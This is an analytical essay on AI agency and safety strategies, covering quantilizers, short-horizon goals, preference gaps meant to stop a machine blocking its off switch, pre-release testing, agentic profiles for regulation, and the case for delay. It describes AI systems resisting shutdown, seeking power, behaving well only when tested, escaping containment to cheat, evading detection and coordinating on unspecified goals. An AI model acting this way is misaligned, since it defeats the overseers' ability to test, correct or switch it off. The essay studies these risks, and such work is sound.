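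Another objection is that a system without agency would fall behind. Chai and Railton argue that acting is one of the main ways of learning, because the results can contradict what the agent expected. They point to AlphaZero, which became stronger at chess and Go by playing against itself than it could have by studying human games. Bengio and his co-authors instead emphasize that AlphaGo's successors could generate endless practice games because they had a perfect world model, the rules of Go. Both are right about Go, where the rules are known and mistakes are harmless, but in medicine or engineering somebody has to discover the rules by experiment.

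Scientist AI would propose the experiments most likely to decide between its theories, and humans would carry them out. LawZero also describes a generator that produces creative ideas and a neutral estimator that evaluates them. This design keeps some of the benefits of acting but slows experiments. The delay may be acceptable for a drug trial that takes months anyway, but it would be a serious drawback for a software project in which an agent runs a thousand tests a day. Scientist AI is therefore more likely to succeed as a research tool and guardrail than as a replacement for the agents that companies already sell.

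### Removing only the dangerous traits

Agency may be a collection of traits, only some of which make a system dangerous. If so, developers could limit those traits and keep most of what makes agents useful.

A system with short-term goals may have less reason to gain power, because gaining power usually takes time before it helps. Suppose a machine makes one part an hour. It could stop for 10 hours to take over a second workshop, and then make two parts an hour. If its goal covers only the next 15 hours, it does better by staying where it is, which yields 15 parts instead of 10. If its goal covers the next 100 hours, expanding yields 180 parts instead of 100. The break-even point is 20 hours.

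A short horizon doesn't stop a machine from seeking power that pays off at once, such as a password left in a file. Developers can also undo the limit without noticing. If they score the machine after 15 hours by how many parts the workshop is likely to make in future, taking over the second workshop will score well, and the machine will act as if it had a long-term goal. The same can happen when a coordinating program links many short tasks into one long project.

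Developers could also limit how hard a system optimises by making it a quantilizer, which picks at random from the best-scoring actions in a trusted pool. Sampling from the top 10% makes each action at most ten times as likely as it was in the pool, so expected harm rises at most tenfold. If one in 10,000 of the plans a team of engineers would propose is catastrophic, a quantilizer sampling from the top 10% of those plans would choose a catastrophic one at most one time in 1,000. A system that always took the highest-scoring plan would choose a catastrophic one whenever it scored highest.

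The limit applies to each decision, so the risk grows with use. In the worst case, 1,000 independent decisions, each with a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe, give a 63% chance of at least one catastrophe, compared with about 10% if the engineers made the decisions. The method also limits the chance of a brilliant plan. If the engineers would think of a certain plan once in a million attempts, a quantilizer that samples from the top 10% picks it at most once in 100,000. Quantilizers are therefore better suited to doing familiar work well than to finding solutions no human would think of.

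An agent can have gaps in its preferences without being open to exploitation, as EJT's argument about completeness suggested. One design uses such gaps to remove the agent's reason to resist shutdown. The agent prefers one outcome to another only if it runs for the same length of time in both.

A hypothetical machine will have made 3 gadgets if people switch it off at noon, or 10 if they switch it off in the evening. It could give up one gadget to block the switch, which would raise its chance of running until evening from 50% to 90%.

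| | Gadgets if switched off at noon | Gadgets if it runs until evening | Expected gadgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | 3 | 10 | 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 10 = 6.5 |
| Block the switch | 2 | 9 | 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.3 |

A machine that maximises the expected number of gadgets blocks the switch. A machine with the gaps compares 2 gadgets with 3, and 9 with 10. Blocking yields the smaller number in both cases, so the machine leaves the switch alone.

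This design works only while blocking the off switch has some downside for the machine. If the machine could gain useful parts by dismantling the switch, it would have a reason to do so. Training could also close the gaps in the machine's preferences, because developers usually reward finished work, and a machine that stays on finishes more of it. The design also helps only if people notice a problem and use the switch in time.

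Each of these limits restricts a different trait, so developers can combine them. But they all make an agent less useful, so companies under competitive pressure have a reason to loosen them. Better evidence about which traits cause the danger would show which limits are worth the loss of usefulness.

### Checks before release and rules based on profiles

If researchers could identify a model's goals, developers could test for dangerous ones and withhold the models that fail. The value of such a test depends on how often it misses dangerous models. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of new models have a dangerous goal, and that a test catches 80% of these but also wrongly fails 10% of safe models. About 1.2% of the models that pass are then dangerous. If models often recognise the test and behave well during it, so that it catches only 20% of the dangerous ones, the share rises to about 4.5%,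 close to the 5% expected with no test. The hidden misbehaviour of Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed that this problem is real.

A clearer account of agency would improve the tests by showing what to vary. A safety team worried about a model having long-term goals should offer it something whose benefit comes only later, while a team worried about a desire for resources could adapt the experiment with the useless key. Bellot's limit on prediction would still apply, because even good tests cover only some of the conditions a model will meet after release.

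Regulators can make useful rules without identifying a model's goals. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel propose describing each system by an "agentic profile" with four dimensions: autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Each dimension has several grades and raises its own problems for design and governance. The ratings and rules in the following table only illustrate how a regulator might use such profiles.

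| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality | Suitable rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic share-trading program | High | High, in one market | Low | Low | Limits on trades and an automatic cut-off |
| Chatbot that advises on any subject | Low | Low | High | High | Tests for dangerous advice, checks on suspicious use |
| General agent with access to a company's accounts | High | High | High | High | All of these, plus approval for irreversible actions |

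A single score might place the trading program and the chatbot at the same level, although they need different safeguards. The profile also makes some philosophical disputes less urgent, because an inspector can find out how long a system runs without approval and which accounts it can use, whether or not it "really" has goals.

The choice of dimensions still depends on a judgement about what matters. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) compares the attributes that 21 scholarly works give to agentic AI. It highlights "temporal coherence", a recent term connected with memory, which other writers discuss under different names. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's profile has no separate dimension for memory, or for whether a goal persists from one task to the next, though persistence is central to the fear of power-seeking. Regulators should add persistent goals to the profile if research showed that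 they caused most of the danger, but could concentrate on efficacy if it showed that broad access to computers mattered more.

A chatbot's profile changes when a customer connects it to a bank account, so rules have to apply to the product as it is used, and it has to be reassessed whenever somebody gives it important new tools.

### The case for delay

If agency comes with capability and nobody can reliably limit it or read a model's goals, the other strategies become much weaker. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* then appeals to the precautionary principle: if an experiment could cause extremely severe harm and the probability is unknown, people should not run it until they understand the risk better. Bengio and his co-authors compare AI with geoengineering, where scientists hold back because their climate models may be wrong. They also cite surveys in which many machine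 learning researchers put the chance that superintelligent AI would lead to catastrophe above 10%.

The incidents of 2026 made this case more urgent. In September, Bengio wrote in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* that agents had escaped their containment to cheat on tasks, tried to avoid detection, and coordinated towards goals that nobody had specified. Five days later, BNN Bloomberg reported his call for guardrails similar to nuclear arms controls (*‘We’re losing control,’ Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio warns*, 2026). That comparison implies agreements between governments, because a single developer that stops does not stop its rivals.

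The main reply is that delay does harm too. AI could speed up medical research, and people who would have lived with an earlier treatment may die while they wait. Suppose a year's delay causes a million such deaths. Human extinction would kill about 8 billion people, so the delay would prevent more deaths than it caused if it cut the chance of extinction by more than one in 8,000, even without counting future generations. Supporters of delay can therefore accept that it would cause many deaths, but they have to show that it would lower the risk of extinction.

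A clearer account of agency might not change the choice of strategy if less careful developers carried on. In the government's choice between tool-like AI and delay, if a rival would build the system anyway half the time, the expected loss from delay would be 20 + 2.5 = 22.5 if agency is optional and 20 + 20 = 40 if it arises anyway, or 31.25 on average. Building tool-like AI would be better, with an average loss of 22.5. Bengio thinks it very unlikely that anyone will stop the growth of AI capabilities, which is one reason he works on a technical alternative. His 2025 plan adds that people may one day need a safe superintelligent agent to defend themselves against a dangerous one.

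A short delay for a definite purpose is easier to justify than an indefinite one. If rivals also wait, and a pause that adds a loss of 4 reveals whether agency is optional, the total expected loss is 4 + 12.5 = 16.5, which is lower than for either building at once or delaying indefinitely. A pause that produces no new knowledge only adds the loss of 4. Anyone who proposes a pause should therefore say what researchers would learn during it and what result would end it.

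A clearer account of agency would also make it possible to delay a narrower range of AI systems. At present, it is hard to specify which systems to delay except by naming the most powerful models. If long-term goals and freedom to act were the main sources of danger, governments could hold back systems that combine the two while allowing medical prediction, translation and other bounded uses to continue. Such a delay would forgo fewer of AI's benefits, and companies might find it easier to accept.

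### Measures that help in every scenario

Some measures make sense whether or not advanced AI turns out to be an agent, because they address weaknesses that a hostile AI or a criminal could exploit and that an ordinary mistake could expose.

| Measure | If the system is an agent | If it is a tool |
|---|---|---|
| Give it only the access its task needs | It has less power to misuse or build on | A careless or malicious user can do less damage |
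| Protect the model's weights from copying | It cannot easily run elsewhere | Criminals cannot remove its safeguards |
| Require separate approval for irreversible actions | People can stop a harmful plan before its last step | People can catch a false alarm or a bad forecast |
| Keep logs that the system cannot alter | Investigators can detect deception | Investigators can trace errors and misuse |
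| Keep people able to work without it | They can afford to switch it off | A fault does not become a disaster |

Independent estimates of harm belong on the same list, since a guardrail can check a human's request as well as an agent's plan. But the measures need to be stronger if the system is an agent. A log that is good enough for finding honest mistakes may be useless against a system that can predict how investigators will read it. Where it takes little extra effort, developers should design for an intelligent opponent even if they doubt they have one.

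Research can follow the same principle. Bengio and his co-authors recommend "anytime preparedness", working on quick, imperfect safeguards and slower, more ambitious ones in parallel so that the best available protection is ready whenever it is needed. For LawZero, this means adapting existing models into guardrails while developing a Predictor that it can train from scratch.

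## Is agency really so poorly understood, and can the research help in time?

Research on agency can change a decision only if people are confused about agency in ways that matter for safety, and researchers can clear up that confusion before governments and companies have to choose. Even people who do this research disagree about whether each condition holds.

### Confused, or just complicated?

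Theorists influenced by MIRI often say that "we are confused about agency", usually as a reason to delay advanced AI until they have worked out certain mathematics. Cole Wyeth, a researcher in the field, questioned this claim in *We are confused about agency* (February 2026).

Being confused in this sense means lacking the right concepts, as mathematicians did for infinity before Cantor. Wyeth thinks we understand agency better than they understood infinity. Statistics, decision theory, economics, game theory and learning theory all describe agents and share concepts such as probability. Together they very likely supply most of what a theory of agency needs. Seeing how they connect takes years of study, which Wyeth admits to not having finished.

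Wyeth compares agency to biological life. All living things are subject to evolution and thermodynamics, and most carry their genetic information in DNA, but their mechanisms are too varied for a short formula to cover. Agency may be intricate in the same way. Wyeth is only about 65% confident that "confused" is the wrong word for our understanding of agency.

Wyeth does agree that some narrower questions are confusing. Nobody knows exactly what it would mean for people to be able to read what a powerful learning system knows, or whether that is possible. It is also unclear what it takes for one system to reliably let another correct it, a property called corrigibility. Wyeth would rather work on these problems directly.

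One commenter replied that the slogan never meant that there was no theory. In the commenter's view, expected utility maximisation is a theory of agency, but its anomalies suggest that there is a better one to be found. The commenter added that physicists before Einstein could also have pointed to many accurate equations that used space and time. Wyeth answered that expected utility works well for ideal agents, and that there is no particular reason to expect an elegant theory of agents with limited computing power. Another reader argued that a theory of limited agents should turn into the theory of ideal agents as the limits are lifted. Wyeth pointed out that such a theory would have to meet this condition, but that this doesn't show that the theory exists.

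The comparison with biology also supports both sides. Before Darwin, biologists had a large literature and Linnaeus's system for classifying species, and they might well have thought they had the concepts they needed. Even in 1900, biologists knew nothing of the networks through which genes regulate one another. Wyeth suspects that today's understanding of agency is more formal and more unified than biology was in 1800, but isn't sure of the history.

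The size of a literature is therefore poor evidence of how well agency is understood. Cases where the existing concepts lead to a bad answer or none are better evidence. Two examples are the five-and-ten problem and the question of what a language model is aiming at during a long software task. Both fit Wyeth's view that the confusions are specific, but they also fit the view that the specific confusions have a common source.

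The practical disagreement is about whether anyone can solve the narrow problems separately. One commenter doubts it, because a mind that can modify itself may discard whichever part its designers were relying on, and they would need a general understanding of minds to know which parts last. Wyeth replies that it is often easier to design one thing that works predictably than to check an arbitrary one. For example, programmers can write programs they can verify, although they can't verify every program. This is a good answer for someone building a system from scratch with safety in mind, as LawZero hopes to do. It helps less with the agents companies already sell, which developers trained without knowing what the result would look like inside.

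### Is "goal-directed optimiser" like "chair"?

Shimi's critics also raised a more radical objection, that there may be nothing about agency to understand. Philosophers call a category a natural kind if its members share many features for a common reason, as samples of gold do. Agents may be more like chairs, which people can usually recognise although nobody expects a science of them.

Alex Turner's *Danger of suggestive terminology* raises this worry about the vocabulary of AI safety. Turner, who earlier proved the theorems about power-seeking that Thorstad criticises, now lists "power-seeking", "agents", "reward" and "optimization pressure" among terms that bring in assumptions nobody has argued for. The essay repeats old advice that AI programmers who call a program's main loop "understand" should rename it "G0034" and see whether anybody is still convinced that the program understands.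 In a footnote, Turner finds something "weird" in people who say they worry about goal-directed optimisers, aren't sure what those are, and so will work on deconfusion.

In the LessWrong discussion of the essay *Dreams of AI alignment*, a commenter suggested that some people have too little evidence that a phrase they use names a real thing that only needs formalising. The commenter compared them to someone who points at a blank map, announces that a dragon lives there, and then admits to not knowing what a dragon is.

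Others answered that AI safety researchers inherited the concept from decision theory, which economists have found useful for decades, and that current AI agents are already well described as pursuing goals, if only the ones in their instructions. A sceptic in the same exchange accepted that people will build AI that acts autonomously to complete tasks, but denied that real systems will have the internal structure that the classic risk arguments assume, one built around choosing actions for their consequences. Evidence that agents carry out long tasks supports only the prediction of autonomous AI, which both sides accept.

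Renaming things, as Turner recommends, is a fair test of an argument. One defender of a well-known argument for AI risk replaced the word "reward" with "thing that resulted in reinforcement" and said the argument still held. Turner disagrees about that argument, but the renaming at least lets them argue about a particular step. Another commenter prefers to keep one typical example in mind. If someone says that unbounded optimisation leads to a takeover, one can ask for a case, such as an AI that wants to make as many left shoes as possible, and then ask whether anything like current AI would "want" shoes in that sense.

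The best answer to the objection is that deconfusion doesn't assume that agency is a natural kind. *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) quotes Demski as saying in 2018 that he doesn't think there is "a true rationality out there in the world". He works on the subject because something about it still confuses him even after accepting that there isn't one. Finding out that "agent" is a loose label for several separate properties would also be a result.

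If a concept picks out a real kind, as "gold" does and "chair" doesn't, then knowing that something belongs to it should let you infer things that weren't part of the definition. "Agent" passes this test to some extent, since Richens's theorems derive a world model from competence. You can therefore infer more from "agent" than from "chair", but nobody has yet derived the feature that matters most for the risk argument, the pursuit of power, without making strong assumptions about the goals.

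### Four ways that a theory might make AI safer

Even a successful theory of agency would still have to lead to safer machines somehow. Rice and Manheim distinguished four ways this could happen, and found that supporters and critics of MIRI's programme often had different ones in mind. The last column of the table compares each with results described in earlier sections.

| Case | What the theory would do | What has to be true | Evidence so far |
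|---|---|---|---|
| Incidental utility | Help with some safety problems, with no claim to be the most important research | Some results are useful | Fairly good: programs that cooperate by reading each other's code, and a method for handling unproved statements |
| Deconfusion | Help people to avoid, detect and explain failures, even without an exact theory | An imprecise theory is enough to help | Some: causal graphs with mechanisms exposed a mistake about recommender systems |
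| Precise specification | Let people build at least one capable agent that they understand | An exact theory exists, and practical systems can use it | Weak: AIXI is exact, but no computer can run it |
| Prediction | Let people predict roughly what any agent will do, however they built it | An exact theory covers every agent, including opaque ones | Mixed: theorems about world models cover broad classes of agent, but Bellot's result limits prediction |

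Prediction is much more ambitious than precise specification, because it requires that people can understand every system rather than at least one. Critics had attributed it to MIRI researchers, but Rice and Manheim found no MIRI researcher who had argued for it. John Wentworth, who worked outside MIRI, said he was aiming for it. He compared the theory he wanted to statistical mechanics, which adds nothing in principle to the laws governing single particles but is the only practical way to predict much about a gas.

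Supporters of every case except incidental utility claim that alignment is hopeless without this research. That is true only if AI safety is a real problem, other research such as work on machine learning is unlikely to solve it, and at least one of the three remaining routes works. Two of those routes depend on an exact theory existing, so they would probably fail together.

Rice and Manheim call a theory precise if people can build on it through two or more levels of abstraction. They give the example of economists who try to get from personal preferences to markets and from markets to inflation. Shah expects theories of rationality to remain too imprecise to build on in this way, and Paul Christiano has suggested that the details of good reasoning may simply be messy. Precision matters more when there are more steps between the theory and the machine. A theory might have to carry over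 to a design, the design to a training method, and the method to the finished system. If each step has a 70% chance of holding, the whole chain has about a 34% chance.

Daniel Dewey, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, thought that even an exact theory might be too demanding to apply to practical systems. He also objected that the theory would be irrelevant if it arrived after companies had built superintelligent AI by other means. Wei Dai has worried that the research might succeed but speed up AI capabilities more than safety, and gave this as a reason for giving up his own work on decision theory.

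These criticisms weaken the deconfusion case the least, because it doesn't depend on an exact theory, but it is also the hardest case to check. The correction about recommender systems is a good example of the benefit it predicts, but one corrected mistake doesn't show that alignment would be hopeless without such corrections. Richard Ngo has also pointed out that experimental work on machine learning removes confusion.

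### Who still does the research, and how long it takes

Wyeth notes that MIRI has shifted its focus to education and communication, which makes sense if the problem is that humanity in general, rather than every expert, fails to see that nobody is ready to build superintelligent AI safely. MIRI may have concluded that the theory won't arrive in time, or that people already know enough to justify stopping. Neither conclusion implies that the theoretical problems were unimportant. Demski announced in August 2024 that he was leaving MIRI and looking for funding.

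The research has since spread across smaller groups. LessWrong's *Agent Foundations*, an index of posts on the subject, lists conferences at Carnegie Mellon University in 2025 and 2026, a symposium in April 2026 on applying algorithmic information theory to AI safety, and the launch of AIXI Labs in July 2026. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on a mathematical theory of learning agents, released three papers on sequence prediction between April and September 2026. Levine names Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the UK's AI Security Institute among the grantmakers for AI safety. Most of the field's output is still mathematics about idealised agents, and no AI developer is known to have changed a system because of it.

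Some people in agent foundations would like the field to be much larger. In *What's next for the field of agent foundations*, a November 2023 dialogue recorded by Gietelink Oldenziel and Ammann, one participant said that agency seems like something that should have a neat mathematical formalism, and that there was not much evidence so far that it doesn't. The participant wanted many people from different fields to think about it, in the hope that a small fraction would discover something fundamental. But the shortage of evidence against a formalism means little if few people have tried to find one, and even if the plan worked as hoped, most of the people recruited would find nothing.

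Readers of the dialogue *What's next for the field of agent foundations* disagreed about what to ask of such people. One argued in a comment that it is a mistake to demand a clear path to impact from all research, since many great scientists had none, and that an early focus on narrow problems can produce the wrong kind of concepts. Another objected that new researchers need some view of which problems matter, and asked for a list of the most important ones. A third would pursue the theory of agents as a subject in its own right, motivated by AI safety but not judged by how much it contributes to it. That is a reasonable way to do science, but a funder who accepts it can't also justify the money by an urgent need for safer AI.

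The timetable is a problem for everyone who does make that case. Altair published his agenda in June 2023 and allowed six years for a substantial body of results, which gives him until mid-2029. Even if the time horizon of AI systems on software tasks doubled no faster than every seven months, it would reach about 620 hours by then, or nearly four months of full-time human work. A commenter on Wyeth's post put AI safety research at roughly the level of the rocket equation, which Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published in 1903, some 66 years before the moon landing.

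### What changes when AI can prove theorems

These estimates assume that humans do the mathematics. Levine lists the disproof of the unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry, among the discoveries that AI systems have contributed to. AI has also helped correct a result in the theory of agents. In 2019 Andrew Critch published a theorem stating that programs can cooperate by reading each other's code even if they search only for proofs up to a certain length. In 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol found a gap in the published proof and proposed a repair. Critch corrected the theorem's hypothesis in July, and other researchers have written a computer-checkable proof of a version of the theorem.

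Proving a theorem is only part of the work, though. Levine imagines a tool that produces a correct formal proof of a weaker statement than the mathematician intended. A proof checker would accept the proof, because the error is in how the task was defined.

The theory of cooperating programs has an example of the difference between proving theorems and finding the right concept. A program called CliqueBot cooperates only with exact copies of its own code. It is easy to prove that two CliqueBots cooperate and that nobody can exploit them, but a CliqueBot won't cooperate with a program that does the same thing and differs only in spacing. FairBot cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. There are correct theorems about both programs, but somebody had to see that FairBot is closer to what people mean by a good cooperator, and no proof about CliqueBot would have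 revealed that.

Levine's article contains eight open problems for mathematicians, which leave different amounts of this judgement to the solver. One is based on the game in which a program learned to run to the right instead of reaching the coin. Levine asks for the probability that a small network still learns to run right in a one-dimensional version where the coin is placed at random in a fraction ε of training episodes. The terms are all fixed, so this problem is well suited to an AI. Another problem concerns the plateaus on which training stalls before it suddenly improves. Theorists measure how many nearby settings of a network fit the data almost as well as the current one, but this measure fails on the plateaus because some nearby settings fit better. Levine asks for the right replacement and says that here "the definition itself is part of the problem".

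Most of the difficulty in understanding agency lies in defining it. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues more broadly that progress in AI capabilities currently favours getting measurable things to work, while alignment depends more on having the right concepts.

Suppose a six-year programme would spend two years on proofs and four on finding definitions. If AI reduced the time for proofs to almost nothing, the programme would still take about four years. But faster proofs should also speed up the search for definitions, because researchers reject a definition when they see that it has an absurd consequence. Shah's construction gave them such a reason to reject the idea that every utility function is a goal. An AI that worked out the consequences of a hundred candidate definitions overnight could keep researchers from holding on to bad ones for years. If that halved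 the time for definitions, the programme would take about two years.

AI can also suggest what to work on. One night in July 2026, Claude Fable wrote about 200 pages of open problems while Levine slept. He had GPT-5.6 Sol check whether they were really open, well-posed and plausibly relevant to AI safety, and those that passed became the basis of a public list. Well-posedness is the easiest of these to check. Relevance to safety is harder to check because people in the field already disagree on such judgements.

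Experiments on automated safety research show the same division. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), automated researchers built with Claude Opus 4.8 each worked on one known fault, such as deception or flattering the user. Their best methods produced significant reductions across ten faults, and these carried over to a new benchmark, to longer conversations and to models up to 4.7 times as large. Giving them human ideas to start from did not help. The results are impressive but bear on agency only indirectly, because somebody had already described each fault well enough to measure it, whereas there is no agreed measure of whether a model has a long-term goal of its own.

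Without such a measure, automated research could make matters worse. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that such research could lead people to believe that a dangerously misaligned AI is safe, even if the AI agents doing the research don't sabotage it. The agents would have to work towards proxies for alignment, and they could produce so much evidence that people overlook errors shared by many of the results. For example, a thousand machine-checked theorems about a poor definition of agency would all be correct but mislead people in the same direction. As AI makes proofs easier to produce, it becomes more worthwhile for theorists to work on the definitions, and on concrete cases that would show a definition to be wrong.
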